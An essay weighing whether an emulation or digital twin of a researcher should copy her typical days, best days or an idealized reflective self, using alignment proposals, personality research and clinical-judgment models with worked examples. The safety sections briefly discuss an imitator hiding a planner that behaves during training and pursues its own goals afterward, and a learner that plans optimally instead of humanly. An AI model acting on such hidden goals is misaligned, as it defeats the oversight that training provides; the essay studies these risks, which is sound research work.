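# Which version of a person should an emulation copy: the typical day, the best day, or an idealized reflective self?

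## Three versions of a person that an emulation could copy

An emulation of a person is a system built to answer or act as that particular person would. The idea is older than language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described software that models a brain in enough detail to reproduce its mind. They used the term "person emulation" for software that reproduces a particular individual's mind. Nobody has built such an emulation of a human being. Today people build a cruder version, a language model that draws on someone's interviews, messages or papers and answers in that person's place. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this a personal digital twin. They distinguish it from a simulation of a demographic type or a fictional character because a real individual's behavior and preferences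 keep changing, and the twin has to follow them.

Some researchers would not call a language model an emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes sharply between emulation and simulation, and gives a language model trained on a person's diary as an example of simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there is none. This distinction matters a good deal for how faithful a copy can be, but less for which version of the person to copy, since anyone who runs a scanned brain or a diary-trained model has to decide what condition the person should be in. Below, "emulation" covers both kinds of system.

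### Why copy a researcher

Most of the interest in copying researchers comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith gives the usual reason for automating that work. Learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult research in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

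Imitating people is one way to get more of them. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) said that imitations could run much faster than a person thinks, and in great numbers. It proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images and videos, recording what they type in response, and training a model to predict the typing. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Cole Wyeth proposes adding recordings from the person's brain, which make her next action easy to predict. He would then give the learner older and older recordings, so that it has to rely on a model of her. He imagines that people who could run themselves faster would do alignment research at a hundred times the present speed.

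Safety is another motive for emulating people. Jan Leike and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should itself be aligned, and suggested that such agents might serve as "research assistants" for other alignment work. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) replies to six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction. Wyeth is sympathetic to the approach but doubts that imitation by massive neural networks is safe by default. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) that developers could train agents to predict the actions of the most reasonable people on Earth, and that trusting these simulations is at least as good as trusting those people,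 to the extent that the simulations are faithful.

Several of these proposals already pick a version of the person, mostly in passing. Leike and colleagues note that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that imitators usually beat humans by acting faster and smoothing out human inconsistencies. But a researcher's inconsistencies are part of how she behaves, so a copy without them doesn't reproduce some of her days. In the 2019 post, the people in the house can be "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions", and happiness comes and goes. A commenter under that post asked how a predictor could concentrate on a person's values and strategic reasoning without wasting effort on her error tendencies and physiological quirks, but whether that effort is wasted depends on what the copy is for.

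### What "as she would" leaves out

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) states the aim of imitation as making events unfold much as they would have if the person imitated had been acting the whole time. This leaves open which version of the person to copy, because the same person acts differently after a bad night, in a hurry, or with an afternoon to spare.

Some of the clearest figures on how often experts change their answers to the same question come from medicine. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, reanalyzed data in which 102 radiologists judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The median radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. In a second dataset, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine twice and changed 13% of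 their diagnoses. When a doctor has given two different diagnoses for the same case, an emulation of that doctor has to choose between them.

Some of that variation has little to do with the doctor's condition. Litvinova and colleagues model a judgment as a small sample of the cues in a case, so a second look can draw a different sample even if the doctor is just as rested. Their data fit the model, since individuals most often reversed themselves on the cases that also divided the experts. Measuring the same person on many days gets closer to the effect of condition itself. The University of Toronto's *How much difference does being mentally sharp make?* describes such a study, led by the psychologist Cendri Hutcherson, which followed students for twelve weeks with brief daily tests of the speed and accuracy of their thinking. The gap between a student's sharpest and dullest days was equivalent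 to about 80 minutes of work. Conscientiousness and self-control predicted how students did on average but did not protect them from off days. The study measured whether students did what they had planned to do, which is quite different from whether an expert's judgment is right.

Larger claims about the effect of a person's momentary state need more caution. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had a language model fill in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and risk as if it were the author of each post. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in scores, and differences between people accounted for the rest. The within-person share includes measurement error, so it is an upper limit on the effect of state. Harry and colleagues argue that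 the pattern is too regular to be noise, and their two scoring methods agreed fairly well on the overall shape of a post's profile (average correlation 0.71). But the methods hardly agreed on individual traits (average correlation 0.06).

Other findings suggest that performance can be stable. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, a paper on tests of cognitive control, lists stress, mood, exhaustion, sleep and time of day among the things that shift performance, but it also cites a laboratory study in which the occasion explained only 2% of the variance. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* found that most examiners' decisions were highly repeatable, with reversals concentrated in judgments about whether a print held enough information for any conclusion. So the gap between a person's good and bad days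 depends on the task. When her answers barely change with her condition, a copy of her ordinary days and a copy of her best days would be nearly the same.

### The three targets

Suppose P(y | q, s) is the chance that the person gives answer y to question q in state s. Her state is her temporary condition, meaning her tiredness, mood, attention and available time. The share of occasions on which she is in state s is f(s). A target is then a rule for which states count.

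The **typical-day target** averages over all her states at the rates at which they really occur:

P_typical(y | q) = Σ f(s) · P(y | q, s), summed over every state s that occurs.

The **best-day target** takes the same average over only the most favorable states she actually reaches, with their shares rescaled to add up to one. The **idealized target** is P(y | q, s*), where s* is a state with more time, information and reflection than she has ever had. She has never been in that state, so f(s*) = 0.

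Take a constructed example. A researcher reviews mathematical proofs, each of which contains a flaw, and the question is whether she catches it.

| State | Share of reviewing days | Chance that she catches the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60% | 0.70 |
| Tired day | 25% | 0.40 |
| Best day | 15% | 0.90 |
| A free month for each proof | never occurred | no record |

Her typical-day figure is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.655, and her best-day figure is 0.90. If she had a free month for each proof, she might catch nearly every error, or she might convince herself of a clever misreading. We can't tell which from her record.

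The entries are chances because she can give different answers in the same state. Suppose 0.70 is her chance on one particular proof, and she reviews it on two ordinary days without remembering the first review. The formula that Litvinova and colleagues use for two independent looks, 2P(1 − P), then gives a 42% chance that her two verdicts differ. A faithful copy of her ordinary days would change its verdict about as often.

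The shares need as much care as the chances, because they count only the days on which she reviews, which may differ from her days in general. If she learned to put proofs aside whenever she was tired, ordinary days would make up 80% of her reviewing and best days 20%, and her typical-day figure would rise to 0.74 although her ability in each state had stayed the same. The question can also affect which state she is in. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe a resident who ignores a flood warning texted by the city but leaves at once when a neighbor knocks on the door. They split behavior into what is stable in a person, the identity that a situation calls up in her (employee, parent, friend), the situation itself, and noise. On that view, the shares for a question should reflect how often she is in each state when that kind of question reaches her. The shares and the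 chances also describe her in a particular year, and so does a copy of her ordinary days. Wyeth expects an emulation made once to drift away from the original's way of thinking unless it keeps studying her.

### The state that never occurred

Proposals for automated research quickly drift toward the idealized target, even though it sounds like the most exotic of the three. In a comment under his post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Clymer suggested building an AI that simulates Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, working for three months. That simulation would create one of Yudkowsky working for six months, and the process would continue to twelve months, twenty-four months and ultimately many decades. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could successfully train an actress to play him without her becoming dangerous. Another commenter objected that many copies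 working for three months cannot in general replace one person working for six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best one and said he had meant it as an illustration.

The ladder does illustrate the role of the person's state. Yudkowsky has done three months of work, and people can examine the results, but nobody has seen what he would conclude after many more decades of work. Although every rung names him, at some point the target stops being the person whose record we have and becomes who he would be under a condition that has never held.

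Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), see no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to become more capable than those people. They see an advantage in a model that predicts people, because it can, in principle, predict someone who would exist only if some condition held, and so produce work that no human it has observed could have produced. Its work is still limited to what some conceivable human could do.

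Specifying s* requires an idealization procedure, which is a list of the changes that turn the actual person into the idealized one. For the proof reviewer, the only change is a free month. A more ambitious list might give her every relevant fact and remove her known biases. Some philosophers use a similar procedure to define what is good for a person. Different lists describe different people, so "what she would think on reflection" is ambiguous until someone specifies the list.

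The aspirational self, the person someone now wishes to be, can differ from the person they would want to be after long reflection. Suppose the reviewer wishes she were quick and decisive, the sort of colleague who returns a proof within the hour. Anyone can record that wish by asking her, but her answer reflects her state today. Long reflection might persuade her that her slowness is what makes her good at the job, or that she would rather do something else. A commenter on Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives the example of people who realize that they don't care about being a lawyer and become monks, and others who tire of being monks and become hippies. While still in practice, the lawyer may well have aspired to be a better lawyer. An emulation trained on that ambition would have copied the better lawyer instead of the monk he later became.

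### Which version, and how good a copy

The choice of target is also separate from the quality of the copy. An emulator that catches the flaw 65.5% of the time exactly matches the reviewer's typical-day rate but falls well short of her best-day rate. It may also be a poor copy of either version if it catches different flaws from the ones she catches.

Some errors are faults in the copy whichever version of the person it targets. The childhood memory that the diary model invented, for example, is false of the person on any day. Harry and Feng argue for a more general limit. Under two stated assumptions, they prove that a simulation built on a fixed profile of a person cannot reproduce the part of her response to a situation that is specific to her, however detailed the profile and however large the model. If they are right, designers need some input that changes with her situation. Their experiments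 do not yet support the proof, because the person-specific signal was close to zero in every system they tested, including one they designed. The proof is about what a given design can copy, so it cannot be used to decide whether the copy should include the reviewer's tired days.

Even a flawless brain emulation would leave open which version of a person to run. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to differ from the original through noise or chaos, as long as it behaves as the original might have under the same disturbance. A perfect copy of the proof reviewer would therefore catch the flaw 40% of the time when tired and 90% of the time at her best. Its operators would have to decide how much simulated sleep she gets, and whether she has an afternoon or a month for each proof.

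## The case for copying the person's ordinary days

The simplest policy for those operators is to give her the sleep and deadlines she really had. This typical-day target follows directly from what she did and how often she did it. The best-day and idealized targets require someone to decide what a better version of her would be like, either by picking out her favorable states or by writing the idealization procedure.

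### What training on a record aims at

The standard way of training an imitator already aims at this target. Designers adjust the model until it gives the recorded answers the highest probability it can, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose they record the person in each state as often as that state occurs, without telling the model which state she was in. Let Q(y | q) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. With a large record, its average score per answer to question q is

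Σ_s f(s) Σ_y P(y | q, s) · log Q(y | q) = Σ_y P_typical(y | q) · log Q(y | q)

The two sides differ only in the order of the sums, because P_typical is defined as Σ f(s) · P(y | q, s). By Gibbs' inequality, an average of this kind is highest when Q equals the distribution that supplies the weights, so the best-scoring model is Q = P_typical.

The proof reviewer from the earlier example has 200 reviews on record, in her usual mix of days, and she caught the flaw in 131 of them (65.5%, her typical-day rate). A model that predicts she catches a flaw 65.5% of the time scores −0.644 per review (in natural logarithms). A model of her best days, which predicts 90%, scores worse, at −0.863, because each of her 69 misses lowers its score sharply. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, the poster describes the same objective as minimizing the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability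 distributions are) from the human's behavior to the imitator's.

Real records often don't show a person's days in their true proportions. A model trained on a researcher's published papers, for example, learns little about the drafts she threw away. Records can also contain signs of her state, such as a message sent at three in the morning, and a model can learn to answer differently when it sees one. And one person rarely leaves enough answers to train on, so the model fills the gaps with what other people would say. Maximum likelihood training moves a model toward the distribution of its training data, but a particular model may stop well short of it.

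### Inheriting the limits of human conduct

The typical-day target also has a safety argument behind it. Cohen and Hutter argue in four steps that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human being has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human.
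4. An advanced imitator is hard to tell apart from a human, because its training pushes it toward that.

Most of their paper defends the fourth step against scenarios in which part of the imitator acquires its own goal and takes control of the rest. In one, which they credit to David Krueger, "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner may learn it instead and plan far better than any person. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit the whole record, and that even very thorough human effort is nothing like optimal planning. They are less sure of their reply to another scenario, in which a hidden planner imitates people during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. They expect training to gradually remove such a planner, because during training it only approves the output of the part that imitates. But they concede that this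 depends on how engineers build the network.

Krueger put his worry somewhat differently in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. A neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the shortcuts and restrictions of human planners, and it would be dangerous until it learned to plan "like a human, warts and all". The poster had just said that the point of imitation is to get a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" optimizer, since people are that kind of optimizer. If so, a person's laziness and caution help make a copy of her safe, and a designer who trains them away to get a better researcher makes the copy less safe.

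Cohen and Hutter's reasoning extends to the choice between versions of a person, though they do not compare them. They infer safety from what people have been observed to do, so the inference weakens as a copy departs from that behavior. A copy of a person's best days departs only a little. People have not taken over the world on their best days, so the argument about extinction applies to that copy nearly as well. But a person's best days are scattered among others, and nobody has seen her go a year without a tired day. The idealized self departs much further. The second step is a claim about people as they are, and nobody knows what a given person would accept after several centuries of reflection. The fourth step also lacks a basis, because there is no real idealized person to compare the copy with.

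Cohen and colleagues have proved a related formal result. Their learner deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person might take, and with the leftover probability it asks her for help instead of acting. The proof puts an upper bound on how likely an event is when the learner acts in her place, if that event would have been unlikely with her acting the whole time. The requests for help quickly become rare, but the method still needs a demonstrator who can answer them. The person can do this on her ordinary days, or on her best days if the designers wait for them, but her idealized self can't.

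A cautious imitator of this kind might also restrain systems much more capable than people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a powerful planner that is penalized for straying from what the imitator would do. If the people imitated never attempt some dangerous action, the penalty could keep the planner from attempting it too. But when the paper was published, how to approximate the cautious learner practically was an open question, and no leading language model was known to have been trained this way.

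*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that imitating people does not limit a system to human-level ability. Developers train a model on almost everything people have written, so it can plan with more knowledge than any one person has, and they then give it tools and fast search. The paper adds that an imitator might surpass human capabilities just by copying itself. This criticism seems right to me for current language models, to the extent that their training data come from millions of people.

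This objection is weaker against copying the typical day, since a single copy working at the person's own pace has none of these advantages. But the alignment proposals call for copies because they would be fast and numerous. Nobody has observed a thousand copies of the proof reviewer working at a hundred times her speed, and one copy's good conduct at normal speed is weak evidence of how the thousand would behave.

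The argument also covers only extinction. A faithful copy of a person can lie, cut corners or ruin an experiment, just as the person can. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and so imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and life as a copy on a server would be unusual for anyone.

### Moods as part of the person

Personality psychology offers a reason to copy the variation for its own sake. William Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes experience-sampling studies, in which people report on themselves repeatedly during daily life. Participants might carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and rate their current behavior several times a day, from 1 to 7, on five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each person's ratings show how often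 they acted at each level of each trait.

Fleeson found that the typical person varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. Behavior varied about as much as emotion did. Yet people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another, which he ranks among the highest correlations in psychology. He concluded that it is useful to think of a personality as a distribution of behaviors rather than as one level of behavior. That distribution is very close to what an emulation of the typical day would copy, and the stable averages suggest that a few weeks of records could give a fairly good estimate of its center.

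How much a person varies around her average is characteristic of her too. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the amount of variation in people's experiences in one week correlated with the amount in another week, at 0.69 for neurotic experiences and 0.82 for extraverted ones. So a copy that was always even-tempered would lose something that distinguishes her from other people, even if it got her average mood right.

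Researchers disagree about how much of the variation lies within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites earlier work in which differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary personality. Among the older adults, differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variation in experiences and 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviors. Many of these figures come from self-ratings, which may exaggerate how much people's behavior changes.

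These traits also differ somewhat from the quality of a researcher's work. Fleeson presumes that people vary mostly because they adapt to changing situations, and talking less in a seminar than at a party has little to do with fatigue. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* urges psychologists who test thinking to adopt the repeated measurements that their colleagues use for mood and personality. Even if they do, finding that someone regularly reasons worse in the evening would not by itself show that the evening decline is worth copying.

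A better reason to copy ordinary days is that the value of a mental state depends on the task. Impatience makes the reviewer worse at checking a long proof, but it may also lead her to abandon a hopeless one. If designers keep only the states in which she checks proofs well, the emulation may lack her sense of when to give up.

### Giving an emulation explicit states

An emulation can match a person's average error rate without matching how her errors cluster within a day. Suppose the reviewer checks two proofs on the same day and, given her state, catches or misses each flaw independently. A model that draws every answer afresh from her average misses both flaws with probability 0.345², or about 12%. The real reviewer stays in the same state all day, tired or not, so her chance of missing both is 0.60 × 0.30² + 0.25 × 0.60² + 0.15 × 0.10², or about 15%. To reproduce this, an emulation could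 first draw a state, keep it for as long as she would, and base its answers on it. A model given her earlier answers from the same day could also capture some of this pattern without a separate state.

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that represents something like states in words. Given a news story or post and a user's profile, the model describes the user's likely reaction along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. Under emotion, it might write "empathy towards victims". It then reasons from these descriptions to a reply.

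The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs according to a score. A second language model, the judge, compares a batch of the model's descriptions with the real user's reply and scores each description from 0 to 1 for consistency with that reply. It scores the finished replies in a similar way. No one asked the users how they felt, so the only evidence about their states is what they wrote.

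Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six datasets with 26,000 users and 216,000 responses. It beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3% in relative terms, but its average score was only 13.2%, against 9.5% for the same underlying model without the training. They also asked 111 people to write a reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply got the highest similarity rating 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the two competing models.

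The gain suggests that modeling what lies behind a reply helps. It is weaker evidence about good and bad days, because the six dimensions don't include tiredness or available time, and values and many beliefs are too lasting to count as passing states. An emulation of the proof reviewer would need records of her verdicts and of her condition at the time, such as how long she had slept and how many proofs she had already read that day.

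Models trained by maximum likelihood to imitate users' replies did worst, which counts against the likelihood argument. They matched the users' tone, but their replies were too long and often took the opposite side. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards agreement with the single reply the user happened to give. On an ordinary day the proof reviewer would agree with her own earlier verdict 58% of the time, while a model that always caught the flaw would agree with it 70% of the time. Scoring by agreement therefore favors a person's most common answer over her real mixture of answers. But this bias can't account for how often the models reversed people's opinions. With limited data about each person, the models seem to have learned how people write before they learned what they think.

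### Slips and long tasks

Employers don't hire a research assistant for her mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that an imitating agent must show persistently high-quality behavior, even in novel situations, to be useful. A copy that misses six in ten flaws whenever it is tired does not meet that standard.

Some slips, such as typing errors, are easy to remove, but slips in research judgment are harder to identify. If the reviewer doubts a result on Monday and accepts it on Thursday, someone has to know which verdict was right before calling the other a slip, and people want the copy's help with questions they cannot yet answer. Slips are also useful for some purposes. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, want a digital twin for market research to reproduce a person's "characteristic gaps", because a firm wants to know what the customer will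 actually do. An alignment team might likewise want to predict which flaws its human reviewers will miss.

Slips are still unwelcome in the assistant's own work. A more practical reply is that designers who have learned how she answers in every state can still choose to run the copy rested, but they can't recover her other days if they kept only the good ones. I find this a persuasive reason to record and learn from ordinary days, but making this argument means conceding that the copy doing the research should be a best-day copy.

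Learning the whole range of a person's behavior is also harder. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* feared that dangerous AI would arrive before any imitation accurate enough to be safe, since many tasks do not require such a detailed model of people. The poster agreed that tasks such as chess and driving do not, but argued that a system trying to take over the world would need a good model of how people reason strategically.

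Small lapses matter more in longer tasks. Suppose that one lapse ruins a task, that the copy lapses in 1% of steps, and that lapses are independent. The copy then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task. The table also includes a copy of her better days that lapses half as often, and shows the results if either copy checks its work and catches nine in ten lapses.

| Copy | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
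|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days, no checking | 37% | 0.004% |
| Better days, no checking | 61% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary days, with checking | 90% | 37% |
| Better days, with checking | 95% | 61% |

People who have lapses still often finish long projects, because they reread their work and show it to colleagues. Those habits are part of the reviewer's ordinary days, so a faithful copy would have them too, and in this example they help far more than better days do. Her changes of state can even be useful, since she can reread on Wednesday, when she is rested, what she wrote on Tuesday, when she was tired. But the objection still has some merit, because the better-day copy is still well ahead at 1,000 steps. And if the copy works for longer than she ever has, we can't tell from her record whether her checking habits would be enough.

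The copy will also make mistakes that she would not have made. Cohen and colleagues warn that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, and the copy may then face situations that her record does not cover. A record of her ordinary days at least shows how she notices and recovers from mistakes, with more examples than a record of only her best days would contain.

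## The case for copying the person at their best

Employers would rather have a researcher's judgment after a good night's sleep, and copying makes this much easier to arrange. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy workers who are rested and prepared for a task. Each copy works for a few hours and then ends or retires. A fresh copy of the same rested worker takes the next task, so none has to work while tired. Hanson expects this because rested copies get more done, which gives employers who use them a competitive advantage.

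The philosopher John Rawls had a different reason for preferring favorable states. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed testing principles of justice against people's "considered judgments", which they make when conditions favor judging well. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Those conditions could explain a mistake, so a judgment made under them is poor evidence of a person's sense of justice. Similarly, if the proof reviewer approves a proof at two in the morning, her verdict may reflect her tiredness more than her ability. Rawls then asks people to revise their considered judgments through reflection, which can bring them to a state they have never been in.

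### Three meanings of "best"

Hanson and Rawls both choose among a person's states, as we do when we copy her on her best day. But "her best" could also mean her best answers, whatever state she was in when she gave them, or her usual way of judging with the random error removed, so that she always gives the same answer to the same question. These three meanings lead to quite different copies of the proof reviewer, who catches 65.5% of flaws overall and 90% on her best days.

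Suppose designers keep only her best answers, the reviews in which she caught the flaw. All of these answers are correct, but because she has many more ordinary days than best days, 64% of them come from ordinary days, 15% from tired days and only 21% from best days. A copy that works in those states, in those proportions, would catch about 70% of flaws in new proofs.

Designers could remove her random error by having her review each proof many times, with no memory of the earlier reviews, and copying the verdict she gives most often. Suppose half the proofs have a familiar kind of flaw, which she catches 91% of the time, and half have an unfamiliar kind, which she catches 40% of the time. Her average is still 65.5%. Her most common verdict would be right on every familiar flaw and wrong on every unfamiliar one, so the copy would lose her 40% chance of catching the unfamiliar flaws and catch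 only 50% of flaws overall.

| What "best" means | What the designers copy | Flaws the copy catches |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable states | Her answers on her best days | 90% |
| Best results | The states in which she succeeded | About 70% |
| Error removed | Her most common verdict on each proof | 50% |

Removing random error works better for numerical estimates. Suppose a proof will take ten weeks to repair, and the reviewer's repeated estimates average seven weeks with a standard deviation of two. Her average squared error is the square of her bias plus the variance of her estimates, or 9 + 4 = 13. A copy that always answers "seven weeks" has the same bias but no variance, so its squared error is 9. Low-temperature sampling, which makes a language model give its most probable answers more often, also reduces variance without correcting bias.

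### Selecting days by their results

A person's good results depend partly on luck, such as an easy proof or a hunch that happened to be right. Choosing their best results is still tempting because results are usually easier to see than states.

Suppose the quality score for each day's work is the reviewer's average plus an effect of her state that day plus luck. State and luck are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 5. The total variance is 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Her top 5% of days average 2.06 standard deviations, or about 6.2 points, above her overall average. State accounts for 4/9 of the variance, so it contributes only about 2.75 of those points. The other 3.44 come from luck, and restoring her to the same state would not reproduce them.

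If the designers could observe her state directly and choose the best 5% of states, they would gain 2.06 × 2, or about 4.1 points. Selecting by results gives them a worse copy, only 2.75 points above her average, even though the results they select look more impressive at 6.2 points above average.

They can narrow this gap by measuring more. If she does five pieces of work a day, all in that day's state and with independent luck on each, the variance from luck in her daily average falls from 5 to 1. Her top 5% of days then average about 4.6 points above her mean, and 3.7 of those points come from her state. They could also measure her state separately, with short daily tests like those in the University of Toronto's study of students, and choose days by the scores.

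Selecting by results can even teach a copy bad habits. Suppose a researcher works carefully on half her days and takes a risky shortcut on the other half. Careful work always scores +1. The shortcut scores +8 one time in ten and −2 otherwise, for an average of −1. Her overall average is 0, but the top 5% of her days are all days when the shortcut worked. A copy that learns from those days will take the shortcut every time. Unless it can also tell when the shortcut will work, it will average −1, which is worse than the researcher's own average.

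### What people can do and what they usually do

Psychologists who study work distinguish maximum performance, or what people can do, from typical performance, or what they will do day to day. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two among cashiers at 12 supermarket chains. They measured the cashiers' speed and accuracy in ordinary work, and again when the cashiers knew that someone was testing them and wanted their best. The two measures correlated only slightly, according to Cascio and Aguinis's summary in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2001).

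Beus and Whitman's meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), estimated a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance across many studies. If both kinds of performance are normally distributed, a worker at the 84th percentile for maximum performance would be expected at about the 66th percentile for typical performance. The correlation varied with task complexity, the performance measure and the study setting. Ability and the personality trait of openness to experience were more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance.

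These correlations compare people with one another, so they don't measure how far any one person's best is above her usual level. If everyone improved by the same amount under test, the correlation would be perfect however large that amount was. The correlations are more useful for deciding whom to copy. A team that chooses a researcher for her brilliant performance in a test may get someone whose ordinary work is unremarkable, and may be disappointed if it runs the copy under ordinary conditions.

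Sackett and colleagues proposed that the difference comes from motivation. In their account, people reach maximum performance only when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 participants who spent an hour and a half looking up products on two hardware retailers' websites and typing in the prices. The task was deliberately dull, and eight other volunteers left early because they found it too strenuous or boring. Under maximum conditions, the participants' motivation rose. Their performance also became more closely related to their knowledge and skill, and less closely related to whether they chose to focus on the task and how much effort they chose to put in.

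If the aim is to copy a person's ability, there is a good argument for recording her at her best, because her answers reveal less about what she knows when she is bored. Some records may already do this. Cascio and Aguinis point out that employers usually test applicants under conditions that bring out their maximum performance and later judge them on their typical performance. Someone answering questions for her digital twin also knows that her answers matter, so a twin built from interviews may be closer to her best than to her ordinary days.

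But the maximum condition differs from the calm state that Rawls had in mind. A cashier racing through a test under supervision may be anxious, and she has a stake in the result. Her state could be a good one to copy for searching thousands of log files, where the main risk is wandering attention. Rawls's conditions look better for deciding whether a plan is safe, because someone eager to impress an evaluator may be reluctant to say that she doesn't know.

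### Models that outperform the person they copy

The strongest evidence for removing random error comes from research on clinical judgment. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) observed that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue, illness or distraction leads him to judge identical cases differently. Goldberg asked whether a simple model could capture the clinician's strategy without these fluctuations.

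Goldberg used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients, whom other clinicians had already diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, he then fitted a linear formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from 11 of the questionnaire scores. He did not use the correct diagnoses to fit the formulas.

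The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. The figure was also 86% when Goldberg fitted the models on half the cases and tested them on the other half. Even when he fitted them on a tenth of the cases, 72% of the models were more accurate than their psychologist on the rest.

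An equation for accuracy explains how a copy can beat its source:

r_judge = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

r_model = G · R_e

Here r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the correct answer. R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the correct answer from the available information, and R_s measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the judge weighs the information roughly as she should. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, and it is positive when the judge departs from her own formula in the right direction.

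The model weighs the information as the judge does, but in the same way every time. If C is zero, her accuracy equals the model's accuracy multiplied by R_s. Since R_s is below 1 for any real person, the model is more accurate.

When C is positive, some of her departures from the formula contain insight that the model leaves out. In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. With these values, the model gains 0.072 from being consistent and loses 0.046, about two-thirds of that gain, from leaving out insight. The net gain is 0.026. If C had been 0.13, the typical model would have had no advantage.

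For example, our reviewer might reject a tidy proof because she remembers that the author of a cited lemma withdrew it last year. A formula that weighs only the proof's length, its notation and its author's reputation leaves out that fact, so it treats her informed rejection as noise.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of models of their judgments averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when people were less consistent. It was smaller when people had expertise or a chance to learn the task, and when they had to work out the relevant facts themselves instead of being given them.

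Researchers usually meet all of the conditions that favor the human. The average C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. When each group's reported averages are put into the equation, the model's advantage is about 0.13 over novices but only about 0.02 over experts. This calculation is rough, because an average of products can differ from a product of averages, but it suggests that an expert's departures from her own formula are often worth keeping.

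But the evidence on expertise is mixed. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies that gave judges feedback, because people rarely get it in real decisions. Across 35 studies, models again did better than judges overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. In some tasks, the judges did clearly better. When clinicians and students estimated patients' IQ scores from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, the models' correlations with the true scores were 0.14 to 0.19 lower than the judges'.

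A model that outperforms a judge may preserve little of how she judges. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes argued that even formulas that weight every piece of information equally predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. If so, much of the models' success may come from applying any sensible formula consistently, and little from copying the particular judge. Outperforming the reviewer at her job would then be weak evidence that designers had copied her.

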